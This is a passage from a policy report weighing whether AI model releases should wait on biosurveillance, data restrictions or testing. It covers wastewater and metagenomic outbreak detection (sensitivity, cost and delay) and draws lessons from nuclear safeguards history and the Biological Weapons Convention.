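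Some evidence suggests that leaving data out of training makes a difference. Evo 2 and ESM3, a model that generates proteins, both did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers excluded certain viral data. But Evo 2's partial recovery showed that an exclusion by one developer is weak if the data remains freely available. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, makes this point in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She wants legitimate researchers to have the data, but she doesn't want people to be able to download it anonymously.

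The National Academies committee judged that nobody can identify in advance which data to remove to block a risky prediction, such as greater virulence, without also losing related useful predictions, such as whether a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. Developers would mostly have to leave out large amounts of data. Restricting access to data avoids part of this problem, because vetted researchers could still train on everything. But the board would still need to know which data is dangerous, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels are partly a guess. They assume that laboratory measurements of what viruses do matter more than genetic sequences alone, yet some models already make useful predictions from sequences. If larger models can do the same for pandemic viruses, the board would have to rewrite the levels.

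The proposal also covers only new data, so developers could still train models on data that is already public. A laboratory in a country without such rules could also publish equivalent measurements. Once published, data is as hard to recall as model weights. Still, a control on new data could last longer than a hold on a single model, because anyone who lacks the data has to do the experiments. It would also restrict the public less than withholding a general-purpose model, since only specialists use this data.

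### Evidence that could change the decision

The most useful study of the danger would be a larger laboratory trial with current models. A standard calculation suggests that, at the success rate Hong and colleagues saw, a trial would need more than 600 participants, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A longer trial with somewhat easier tasks could need fewer, because more people would finish. The trial should include trained biologists as well as novices, and give some participants access to laboratory robots. If it ruled out all but a small gain for novices, the case for withholding language models would depend on how much they help people who already have skills. A large gain would make an open-weight release much harder to defend, however well outbreaks could be detected.

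SecureBio could measure how long the protection lasts by plotting open and closed models separately on its biology index and comparing the lag between them. Its public dashboard already covers more than three years and nine companies. A two-year lag would give a government time to pass and enforce a screening law during a hold, but a four-month lag would give it time for little more than finishing software that is nearly ready. Researchers could also test the argument about distillation by checking whether the lag grows when a leading company keeps a model private.

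The data proposal needs a different experiment, in which researchers train pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data includes one type of data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic comparisons of this kind. A clear result would mean someone had built the more dangerous model of the pair, so the work belongs in the secure environments the proposal describes.

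## How early a new outbreak can be detected

People who want biosurveillance in place before release expect it to detect a new pathogen while officials can still contain it. Whether it can do so depends on how many people have caught the disease when the first signal appears and how many more catch it while laboratories and officials respond.

### Ways of noticing an outbreak

Clinical reporting starts when a sick person sees a doctor. The doctor orders tests, and the clinic or laboratory reports certain results to a health department. This works wherever there are doctors, and it finds the people who need treatment. But doctors see only patients who feel ill enough to come, and they mostly test for familiar diseases. A virus that spreads silently for years, as HIV did, could infect many people before clinics noticed. Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023), in *Threat Net*, proposed metagenomic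 sequencing of samples from patients with symptoms in hospital emergency departments. Doctors could then identify a microbe for which nobody had designed a test, but only after people fell ill.

Targeted wastewater tests do not depend on anyone seeing a doctor. Infected people shed viral material into the sewers, and laboratories look for a chosen virus with PCR, a method that copies one stretch of genetic code until there is enough to measure. During the 2025 measles outbreak in Texas, wastewater testing detected measles one to three weeks before clinical confirmation, according to *From Elimination to Uncertainty*, an article from the Association of Public Health Laboratories. Paulos, Zulli and colleagues (2026), in *Measles RNA detection in wastewater solids*, tested 11,598 samples from 147 American treatment plants over six months and found measles in 63. The odds of a clinical case within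 seven days were about 15 times as high when a sample was positive as when it was negative.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the target, and the target can change. Wisconsin had two unrelated measles cases in February 2026. Pray, Roguet and colleagues (2026) report in *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* that a widely used test detected one of them, at a wastewater plant serving about 30,000 people, before local officials knew of the patient. The same test found nothing in eight samples from the other patient's plant, because that patient had a variant that was rare when the test was designed. Metagenomic sequencing of that city's wastewater found the virus, and the test's developers released a corrected version on 2 March.

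Metagenomic sequencing doesn't require laboratories to choose a target in advance, but it is inefficient for finding any one virus in sewage, which contains so much other genetic material. Nasal swabs provide cleaner samples. In Boston, SecureBio (2026) has collected more than 16,000 swabs, which it pools and sequences. It has found four coronaviruses other than the one that causes COVID-19, and more than a dozen types of rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. Swabs miss viruses that do not reach the nose, and field workers are unlikely to swab people who are ill in bed.

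Sampling travellers can give a country notice of an outbreak that began abroad. IFP, an American policy institute, describes a programme in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects swabs and wastewater from thousands of international travellers each week. SecureBio's *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* explains that airports empty aircraft toilets into a few shared machines, so a device attached to one can collect a single day's sample from many flights. Neither method covers people who arrive by road or helps much if the outbreak starts at home.

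### How many people catch the disease before a signal appears

A system's sensitivity is the share of the population that has caught the disease by the time a signal appears. A smaller share means a more sensitive system.

For metagenomic sequencing, a simple formula connects this share to the amount of sequencing. A sequencing machine reads short fragments of genetic material, and each fragment counts as one read. Let b be the fraction of reads that come from the virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. Let n be the number of reads a laboratory produces each week, and T the number of viral reads it wants to see before it raises an alarm. The percentage of people infected at the alarm is then

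c = T / (n × b).

A laboratory that doubles its sequencing halves c. A virus that people shed twice as heavily also halves it.

Estimating b is the hard part. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group now called SecureBio Detection, made the first careful attempt. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined 481 wastewater samples from four earlier studies in California, Ohio and Copenhagen with public health estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses at the time. They then used a statistical model to estimate b for each virus and study.

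When 1% of people caught the COVID-19 virus in a week, about one read in 4 million came from the virus in one study and one in 2.6 billion in another. A laboratory that wants 100 viral reads before it raises an alarm would need about 430 million reads a week to detect the virus at that level of infection at the first rate, and 260 billion at the second. Grimm and colleagues think differences between sewers, such as the amount of stormwater, explain part of the gap, and differences in laboratory methods explain another part.

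The table gives their estimates of the yearly cost for one site, again with the alarm set at 100 reads. Each range runs from the most to the least favourable study.

| Virus and method | Alarm at 1% infected | Alarm at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
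| COVID-19 virus, with enrichment | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheap to find because it spreads through faeces. For the bottom row, laboratories used chemical probes to pull the genetic material of about 40 listed respiratory viruses out of the sample before sequencing it. This enrichment saves a great deal of money, but only for the listed viruses and probably their close relatives. Norovirus was not on the list, and its share of the reads with enrichment was a fifth of its share without enrichment in one study and 25 times as high in another.

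Without enrichment, and leaving out the least favourable study, a network of 100 sites would cost $14 million to $27 million a year to detect a virus like COVID-19 with 1% of people infected, and roughly $200 million to $790 million a year to detect it at 0.01%. These figures cover laboratory processing and sequencing, but not sample collection or the staff who assess alarms. A government could afford either network, but it would be less sure of detecting influenza, a leading candidate for the next pandemic. Sequencing without enrichment found no influenza A, and sequencing with enrichment found it in only 13 of 266 samples. Little influenza was circulating at the time, so these data are not enough to judge how well sequencing would detect a large outbreak.

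American laboratories now sequence some samples to a depth of almost a billion reads. Based on the two more favourable studies, the formula predicts that a virus like COVID-19 would trigger an alarm at that depth with between 0.4% and 1.7% of people infected. Lowering the alarm threshold from 100 reads to 10 would allow detection at a tenth of that infection level, but a few stray fragments could then trigger a false alarm.

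The calculation is different for swabs, because detection depends on whether the sample includes an infected person. If 0.1% of people carry a virus, a team has to swab about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one carrier. At 1%, it needs about 300. This assumes that carriers are as likely as anyone else to give a swab, which becomes less true once they feel ill.

### The cost of a slow laboratory

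In a hypothetical city of one million people, infections with a new virus double every four days. One monitoring system can detect the virus once 0.1% of people (1,000) have caught it, and another once 1% (10,000) have. A tenfold rise takes a little over three doublings, so the first system is about 13 days ahead. If its laboratory needs eight days to produce a result, while the second system reports at once, the lead shrinks to about five days, and infections will have reached 4,000 by the time the first system reports.

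Longer delays cancel the more sensitive system's advantage. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announces a plan to cut the time from sample to usable result from 14 days to three. In the invented city, 1,000 infections would grow to about 11,300 during a 14-day delay, so the more sensitive system would raise the alarm after the cruder one. During a three-day delay, they would grow to about 1,700.

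The value of getting results sooner depends on how fast the virus spreads. When infections double every four days, saving 11 days does as much good as making the system nearly seven times as sensitive. If they doubled every 60 days, as they might with a slow and silent infection, saving 11 days would do only as much good as a 14% or so improvement in sensitivity. A country should therefore spend on deeper sequencing if it is worried about a new virus like HIV, and on couriers and night shifts if it is worried about one like Omicron.

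Even a fast, sensitive system detects an outbreak fairly late. Growth from one infection to 1,000 takes ten doublings, or 40 days in this example, and travellers can carry the virus to other cities in that time.

### What the sequencing networks have found

SecureBio and several university laboratories run CASPER, a coalition that sequences US wastewater without targeting specific pathogens. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) released data from 1,206 samples collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025.

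The network detected measles at a treatment plant near Chicago that serves more than a million people. In *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing*, Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) found 43 measles reads among more than 900 million from a sample taken on 14 September 2025. The sequences matched those of a child with measles who was at home or in hospital within the plant's catchment area, and health officials knew of no other case in the region.

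One infection in a million people is far below the shares in Grimm's cost table, but it does not overturn those estimates, because one person may shed unusually heavily and researchers tend to write up the cases they find. SecureBio has since counted 21 measles detections, but it acknowledges that it would have to check how many of its areas had cases it missed to understand the system's sensitivity. The Chicago result also arrived 19 days after sampling, when health departments were already dealing with the patient, so it did not change what anyone did. In March 2026 the network warned local officials seven days after a sample was taken, its fastest time up to then.

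Measles is also an easier test than a new virus, because analysts have its genome and can search for a match. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats* (Bradshaw and Grimm, 2024) divides methods for detecting an unfamiliar pathogen into static ones, which look for suspicious features in a sequence, and dynamic ones, which look for sequences that become more common in a suspicious way. Esvelt's proposal to search for exponential growth is a dynamic method. Dynamic methods are more prone to errors from ordinary changes in who uses a sewer and which microbes live in it, so they work best with large, stable catchments. SecureBio says it has shown that detection without a target list works, but not yet that it can work fast enough to protect people.

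### Who is covered at the end of 2026

The United States has a large wastewater monitoring system for known viruses. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CDC's network grew from 295 sites serving about 12% of the population in 2020 to more than 1,800 serving about 45% in 2024, although the number of sites fell slightly in the final year. Half of the results reached the CDC within seven days of sampling, compared with 14 days in 2022. Laboratories took two or three days to test a sample, and uploading the result typically took another four, partly because most health departments still did it by hand.

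The network can quickly add tests for a known virus. When bird flu spread among dairy cattle in 2024, the number of sites testing for the H5 type rose from 25 to 551 within a year. But its routine monitoring relies on tests for specific pathogens, and its sequencing has concentrated on variants of the COVID-19 virus. Sites cluster in cities, with gaps in rural areas and places without sewers.

Metagenomic sequencing covers far fewer places, and donors pay for most of it. rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* states that no American government programme uses the method at scale. The Nucleic Acid Observatory lists mainly philanthropic funders for CASPER, with some university and federal support. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added $17.2 million, which is meant to cut the time to results to three days within a year, raise output to 80 billion read pairs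 a week and extend the swab programme to three more cities. SecureBio says a system that could protect a whole country would need significantly more money. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, but says that a separate team does that work and that the grant does not limit what it may publish.

RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* attributes low public investment in detection systems partly to a lack of evidence on their cost and performance. It uses a computer model to compare three designs. One starts with patients' symptoms, one with data from wearable devices and one with environmental samples, and all three end in metagenomic sequencing.

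The British government published a new implementation report for its Biological Security Strategy in 2026, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks. A regulator would also want figures on coverage and delay like those the CDC publishes, because having a strategy doesn't mean that a detection system is working.

Sampling wastewater in many countries is clearly feasible. Researchers collected it in 62 cities on six continents between 2017 and 2019 and found more than 2,500 species of virus, according to *Unveiling the global urban virome through wastewater metagenomics*. But this was a research project, and its results came years later, too late to warn anyone of an outbreak. When delegates from 88 countries met at a health security conference in June 2026, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, was growing and funding for pandemic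 preparedness was under significant strain. If the United States held back AI releases only until its own detection system was ready, it would still rely on samples from travellers to detect an outbreak that began in an unmonitored city.

### Where AI helps

AI has been most useful for sorting flagged data before experts review it. SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of sequencing reads for experts to examine, but as the volume grew, even that fraction became almost too much for them to handle. Staff now give the flagged reads to leading general-purpose AI models, along with written criteria and a tool for searching known sequences. The models settle the clear cases, which has cut the experts' workload by about 80%.

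AI can also detect outbreaks without samples. The National Academies report that HealthMap, a system that scans public reports from around the world, identified early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of pneumonia of unknown cause. Their committee thought that future models might use a new microbe's genome to estimate how dangerous it is, but only with larger and better datasets. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict some of that data, so detection teams would need approved access.

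The slow steps are mostly physical, and AI helps less with them. SecureBio expects to save most of its time through better transport, laboratory automation and reorganised computing. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but runs well below that because the supplies are expensive. In the earlier calculation, releasing the new model immediately was better than waiting if the model cut the time needed to build the monitoring by more than half. SecureBio's experience suggests a cut that large is unlikely, and SecureBio achieved the 80% reduction with models it already had.

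The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority of the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan for American defences against biological threats. The Commission wants AI to look for unusual patterns across human, animal, plant and environmental data, which different agencies now hold separately. It also wants tools that trace a pathogen to the laboratory it came from, marks that identify AI-generated sequences, and secure facilities for testing models before deployment. It says datasets, test sites and experts should be ready before a crisis.

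For testing models, that is close to SecureBio's version of monitoring first. For surveillance, the Commission asks for investment but does not ask developers to wait. Its update sets no budget, deadline or level of performance, so nobody could use it to decide when surveillance was good enough.

### From alarm to response

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines that wastewater from three large metropolitan areas contains an unfamiliar respiratory virus whose sequence differs by 15% from known influenza strains. Officials would have to decide whether to warn hospitals, restrict travel or wait for another sample. The Center argues that governments have to build the decision rules, response plans and workforce alongside the technology, or they may end up with "an expensive data generator".

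Some signals will be harmless. In November 2025 CASPER found mumps downstream of an international airport, with a sequence unlike the strains then circulating. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine used outside the United States, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated passenger. Officials will soon lose public support if they react to every unusual signal, but if they wait for certainty they give up the time that early detection was meant to gain.

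Infections keep growing while officials respond, just as they do during laboratory work. Suppose officials in the invented city take 12 days after the alarm to slow the spread. By then, 4,000 infections at the time of the alarm would have grown to 32,000, and 10,000 to 80,000. Even a vaccine developed in 100 days would come too late, so officials would at first have to rely on isolation, protective equipment and a specific test for the new virus.

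Early detection can work very well when a response is ready. In 2013, Israeli laboratories found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat, and health workers began mass vaccination before any child was paralysed. They already had an effective vaccine and a population used to receiving it, which they would not have had with a new pathogen.

Detection may also deter a state that fears being identified, but not a group that plans to claim responsibility or a person who expects to die. Even a state has little to fear from detection alone, because it doesn't show who released the pathogen. In Wisconsin, sequencing linked measles in wastewater to one patient because officials already had a sample from that patient. To link a pathogen to a laboratory, investigators would need reference collections like those the Commission wants the government to fund.

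### A condition that a regulator could check

A law that required biosurveillance before release could set thresholds like those below, similar to the standard of timely detection that nuclear inspectors use. The figures are illustrative, chosen to be demanding but achievable with existing methods.

| Requirement | Illustrative threshold | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Half the population, and the airports that receive 80% of international passengers | About 45% for targeted tests in 2024; a few dozen sites for metagenomic sequencing |
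| Sensitivity | An alarm in nine of ten outbreaks by the time 0.1% of the covered population is infected | About 0.4% to 1.7% for a virus like COVID-19, by the estimate above |
| Speed | Nine of ten results within five days of sampling | Median of seven days for targeted tests; about 14 days for SecureBio's sequencing |
| False alarms | At most two a year that lead to emergency measures | Unknown |
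| Response | A named official decides within two days, and a specific test is ready within a week | Established for measles, but not for an unfamiliar virus |
| Funding | Contracts for at least five years | Mostly grants, for metagenomic sequencing |

The sensitivity threshold should apply separately to viruses that spread through the air, through faeces and through blood. Otherwise a network could pass by detecting norovirus well and still miss influenza. The speed threshold should apply to nine results in ten, because a fastest result of seven days is a poor guide to how long results usually take.

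An outside team should also test the network, not just whoever runs it. The team could release harmless synthetic tracers into sewers on dates the laboratory does not know, then record how many the laboratory finds and how long officials take to act. Such tracers already exist, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Evaluating biosurveillance approaches* suggests large-scale experiments with them. More releases would make the result more reliable. Finding all of 29 hidden releases would give 95% confidence that the network catches at least nine in ten, whereas finding five out of five would be compatible with a network that misses almost half.

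Natural outbreaks can provide a second check. Health departments could list every confirmed measles case in the areas a network covers, then count how many the network found, how many it missed and how often it found one before doctors did. This would cost little, since most of the records already exist, and it would answer the question SecureBio raises about its own 21 detections.

The choice of thresholds largely determines how long a release would have to wait. If SecureBio keeps to its plan, a requirement for only three-day results at existing sites could be met in 2027. National coverage that can detect an outbreak with 0.1% of the population infected would need public money that nobody has yet committed, so requiring it would delay release by several years.

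## What nuclear safeguards show about the order of controls

Nuclear inspectors judged detection by its timeliness long before anyone proposed such a test for AI and biology. Governments have argued since 1946 about whether to share nuclear technology before or after they can detect its misuse, and they have tried both.

### Control before sharing

After the Second World War, the United States committed to seeking international control of atomic energy. A committee chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to do it. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous activities itself, because they did not trust inspectors to police national plants. According to a history from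 Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, Oppenheimer came up with the idea of controlling uranium mining and giving countries only small amounts of ore for peaceful use.

The consultants wanted control to come before general sharing, but saw that control itself required some sharing. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, concedes that the United States would lose its monopoly sooner, since the new agency would need American knowledge to do its work. Oppenheimer and the others acknowledged that sharing even theoretical knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb. Those who want monitoring to come before release face a small version of the same problem, because testers cannot judge an AI model, or build defences with it, until they have access to it.

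In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations, with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterward. Each government asked the other to take the first risk, and the plan failed.

Congress meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which was very close to a monitoring-first rule. It forbade Americans to exchange information with other countries, even on industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. Congress never did. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain, a wartime partner that the act had cut off, tested one in 1952. Soviet spies had obtained important designs during the war, so the secrecy came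 partly too late, and nobody can say how much time it gained. The wait ended because other countries caught up, while the safeguards Congress had demanded still did not exist.

### Sharing before inspection

With the monopoly gone, President Eisenhower reversed the order. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, he proposed an international agency that would collect nuclear material from governments and make it available for peaceful uses. Congress loosened the law in 1954, and the United States began signing cooperation agreements with other countries. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency uses accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA dates its first safeguards system to 1961 and a fuller one to 1965, which it extended in 1966 and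 1968. Eight years passed between Eisenhower's offer and the first rules for checking what recipients did.

India's 1974 nuclear test shows what can happen when countries supply nuclear technology before requiring inspections. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes but did not have to admit international inspectors. In May 1974, it exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the test peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not get the plutonium back.

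By then most governments had accepted a different bargain under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and which India has never joined. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, and in return they may share in peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities.

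The treaty also forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. In 1971 a group of exporters under the Swiss official Claude Zangger began to work out how to apply this rule, and drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose sale requires IAEA safeguards. After India's test, a wider group of suppliers, including France, which had not joined the treaty, agreed on stricter guidelines, published in 1978. These added physical protection, special care with enrichment plants and limits on passing goods to a third country.

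The trigger list requires control before access, but it applies that condition to each sale separately. A buyer can meet it by signing an agreement with an existing inspectorate, whereas the 1946 act made everyone wait for an international system that no buyer could create. An AI company that must wait for a national outbreak-detection system is in much the same position as Britain under the 1946 act, while a laboratory that must pass an identity check before using a strong model is closer to a country buying a reactor under the trigger list.

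A country also has to tell the IAEA about a planned nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and it must supply the design before any nuclear material goes in. The agency can then decide where to measure and where to put its cameras while the plant is still under construction. An AI developer could give evaluators similar notice when it starts training a model, so that their tests are ready by the time the model is.

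### Counting the material

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records how much nuclear material it holds, receives and sends away. At the end of a period, inspectors compare the books with a physical count:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the result is well above zero, somebody may have removed material, but measurement errors can produce the same result. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras, samples from the surroundings and surprise visits.

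INFCIRC/153 defines the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. How fast detection has to be depends on conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table combines the quantities and conversion times in the IAEA's glossary with the agency's traditional detection goals.

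| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
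| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, though inspectors may take longer in countries where they have found no sign of undeclared activity. The traditional goals for the most dangerous materials don't meet even that standard. Suppose inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal every 30 days and always notice a theft, and a thief needs ten days to make the metal into weapon parts. If the theft is equally likely on any day, inspectors discover it in time only if it happens in the ten days before a visit, which is a one-in-three chance. A thief who knows the schedule can start just after a visit and always finish before the next one. Random visits at the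 same average rate would catch about 28% of thefts in time, whatever the thief knew.

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They are estimated for a country that has already built its secret workshops and tested every other part of the bomb, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. But if detection takes as long as conversion, no one has time to respond. The agency therefore describes its purpose as deterrence through the risk of early detection, and admits that it cannot really measure the deterrent effect.

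Governments can also change the material when inspectors cannot be fast enough. Since the late 1970s, many research reactors have switched from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium. A country that diverted the new fuel would need three months to a year, instead of a few weeks, to make bomb parts, which gives the same inspectors far more time.

### What inspectors were not shown

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors visited regularly and found that what Iraq had declared was in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a site they had been visiting for years.

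The agency had always had the right to check that all of Iraq's material was under safeguards, but in practice it concentrated on declared plants. In 1993 it started a set of reforms, known as Programme 93+2, to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. It could introduce some of the measures under its existing powers, but the rest needed new legal authority, which countries could grant by accepting the Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol gives the agency more information, for example about uranium mines, and access to more places. *Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) concludes that the changes after 1991 were the most significant in the history of the system and altered the whole philosophy of verification.

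Adoption of the protocol has been slow because each country decides for itself whether to join. In a text for a 2021 conference, the IAEA counted 136 countries with the protocol in force, a little over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, and complained that its funding had not kept pace with demand. Checks are much weaker in the countries that already had nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors check only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

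Proposals to test AI models before release have the same weakness that Iraq exposed in nuclear safeguards. SecureBio's standard tests would measure what a submitted model can do, but they would miss any model that its developer never submits and any design tool that university researchers post online with their paper. A government that relied on these tests could confirm that developers' declarations were correct, but not that they were complete.

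### Is the alarm faster than the harm?

The nuclear principle can serve as a test for biology. Let D be the time from the start of misuse to the alarm, R the time people then need to stop the misuse, and H the time from the start of misuse to the harm. Monitoring is timely if D + R is less than H.

Use monitoring and synthesis screening can both give warning early enough for the police to intervene. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person starts by questioning an AI model and would need 12 months to produce a pathogen. If the AI company notices after two months and the police need three more to investigate and intervene, seven months remain. If the first warning comes instead from a DNA supplier after six months, three months remain. If the person uses an open-weight model, only the DNA supplier can give warning in time.

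Biosurveillance cannot pass the test in this form, because it has nothing to detect until the pathogen is already among people. Its nuclear equivalent is an instrument that detects explosions, but biosurveillance is far more useful because an epidemic starts small and does most of its harm later. An inspector who discovers missing plutonium on the second day may do no more good than one who discovers it on the fifth, provided that somebody can recover it before the tenth, whereas every day of delay in detecting an outbreak means more infections.

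A detection standard for biosurveillance therefore has to specify a number of infections as well as a number of days. Suppose health workers can trace and isolate the contacts of at most 5,000 infected people, infections double every four days, and officials need 12 days to act. Infections grow eightfold in those 12 days, so the alarm has to come by the time 625 people have been infected. If cleaner indoor air and protective equipment slowed the doubling to eight days, the alarm could wait until almost 1,800 had been infected. Slowing the spread gives a detection network more time, as low-enriched fuel does for nuclear inspectors.

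For a government deciding what to require before release, the test favours use monitoring and synthesis screening over biosurveillance.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People have used the nuclear precedent to support very different policies. In 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI systems would probably need something like the IAEA to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Esvelt modelled his proposed treaty against dangerous virus experiments on the nuclear test bans. Toner, by contrast, rejects non-proliferation as an aim for AI.

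Much of this disagreement is about whether there is a scarce ingredient to control. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and require large, expensive plants. The most powerful general-purpose models also require something scarce, many thousands of advanced chips, which makes the idea from OpenAI's leaders somewhat persuasive. The idea fits biological design tools poorly because they need so little computing power.

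Accounting also detects a theft only if it reduces the stock. A worker who takes plutonium from a store leaves less behind, but a laboratory worker can take a few drops of a virus culture and let the rest grow back, and someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. In both cases the stock would still match the records. A virus culture also has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold, below which a loss is tolerable, because a tiny sample can multiply.

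Inspectors also have a harder time interpreting what they find in biology. Traces of highly enriched uranium need explaining in a plant that is supposed to make only low-enriched fuel, but a protein-design program or traces of a dangerous virus do not need explaining in a laboratory that develops vaccines.

Some things in biology can still be counted. DNA orders, the machines that make DNA and vetted accounts on a hosted model each have a supplier and a recipient, so someone can keep records of them. Kaelber prefers controlling DNA synthesis for a similar reason.

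### Lessons that carry over

Attaching conditions to supply works for AI when the customer continues to need the supplier. A reactor's owner needs fuel, spare parts and advice for decades, and a seller who can cut these off has some power to enforce its terms. A company that hosts a model has even more power, but a developer who publishes weights can't take them back, just as Canada couldn't take back the reactor it had supplied to India after India's 1974 nuclear test. Suppliers also have to act together. Only seven countries began the talks that followed the test, and they still needed years to agree. There are far more makers of synthetic DNA and biological AI tools, so agreement may be harder for them.

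In the nuclear system, the inspector is separate from the supplier. The IAEA says it is not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and takes no part in its work. An exporter may want a sale and a rival may want to block it, but neither decides whether the buyer has kept its promises. OpenAI and Anthropic currently act as both supplier and inspector of their own models. The nuclear precedent is a good argument for separating these jobs, even if no biological agency could count material as the IAEA does.

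The practice of tightening rules after a failure is harder to copy in biology. Suppliers published their guidelines four years after India's test. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and it took another two years for the agency to first conclude that all the nuclear material in a country under the protocol was in peaceful use. These delays were tolerable because neither failure killed anyone directly. A first failure in biology might be a pandemic, which is Bostrom's reason for refusing to rely on trial and error.

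Regulators could instead learn from smaller failures if companies and suppliers had to report them. Anthropic's chikungunya case is one example, and tracers missed in a test of a sewage network would be another. The IAEA publishes a yearly report on its findings, while AI companies choose which cases to describe.

### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

Biology's treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. It had 184 member countries in 2022, according to CBW Events (2022). The Soviet Union joined and then ran the enormous secret weapons programme that Anthropic cites as a warning about vetting.

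Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol on verification in the 1990s. A text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), which conducted the negotiations, would have required each country to send declarations to a new international organisation soon after the protocol took effect. Delegates put square brackets around whatever they had not agreed, including the 60-day deadline, the organisation and the word "verification" itself. The negotiations ended after the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

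The American objection came from a real difference between the two fields. Many of the sites biological inspectors would want to visit belong to drug companies, and the equipment there could serve peaceful or military purposes. Inspectors might therefore learn a great deal about a company's products without learning much about its intentions. Supporters of inspection could reply that the IAEA also had to deal with commercial secrets, and that declarations and visits make a large programme harder to hide even when they cannot show whether a small one exists.

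In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. The members urged it to finish by the end of 2025, but CBW Events (2025) describes a December session that ended with delegates only up to page 21 of a 29-page draft.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends another working group to study mandatory declarations, site visits, investigation of alleged violations and a possible new agency. Any measure would have to provide credible evidence "in a timely, effective and efficient fashion", which is close to the nuclear standard, but the draft specifies no quantities or times. It encourages countries to try out verification methods with industry. It would not create inspectors, but it would raise the number of staff who support the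 convention from four to seven.

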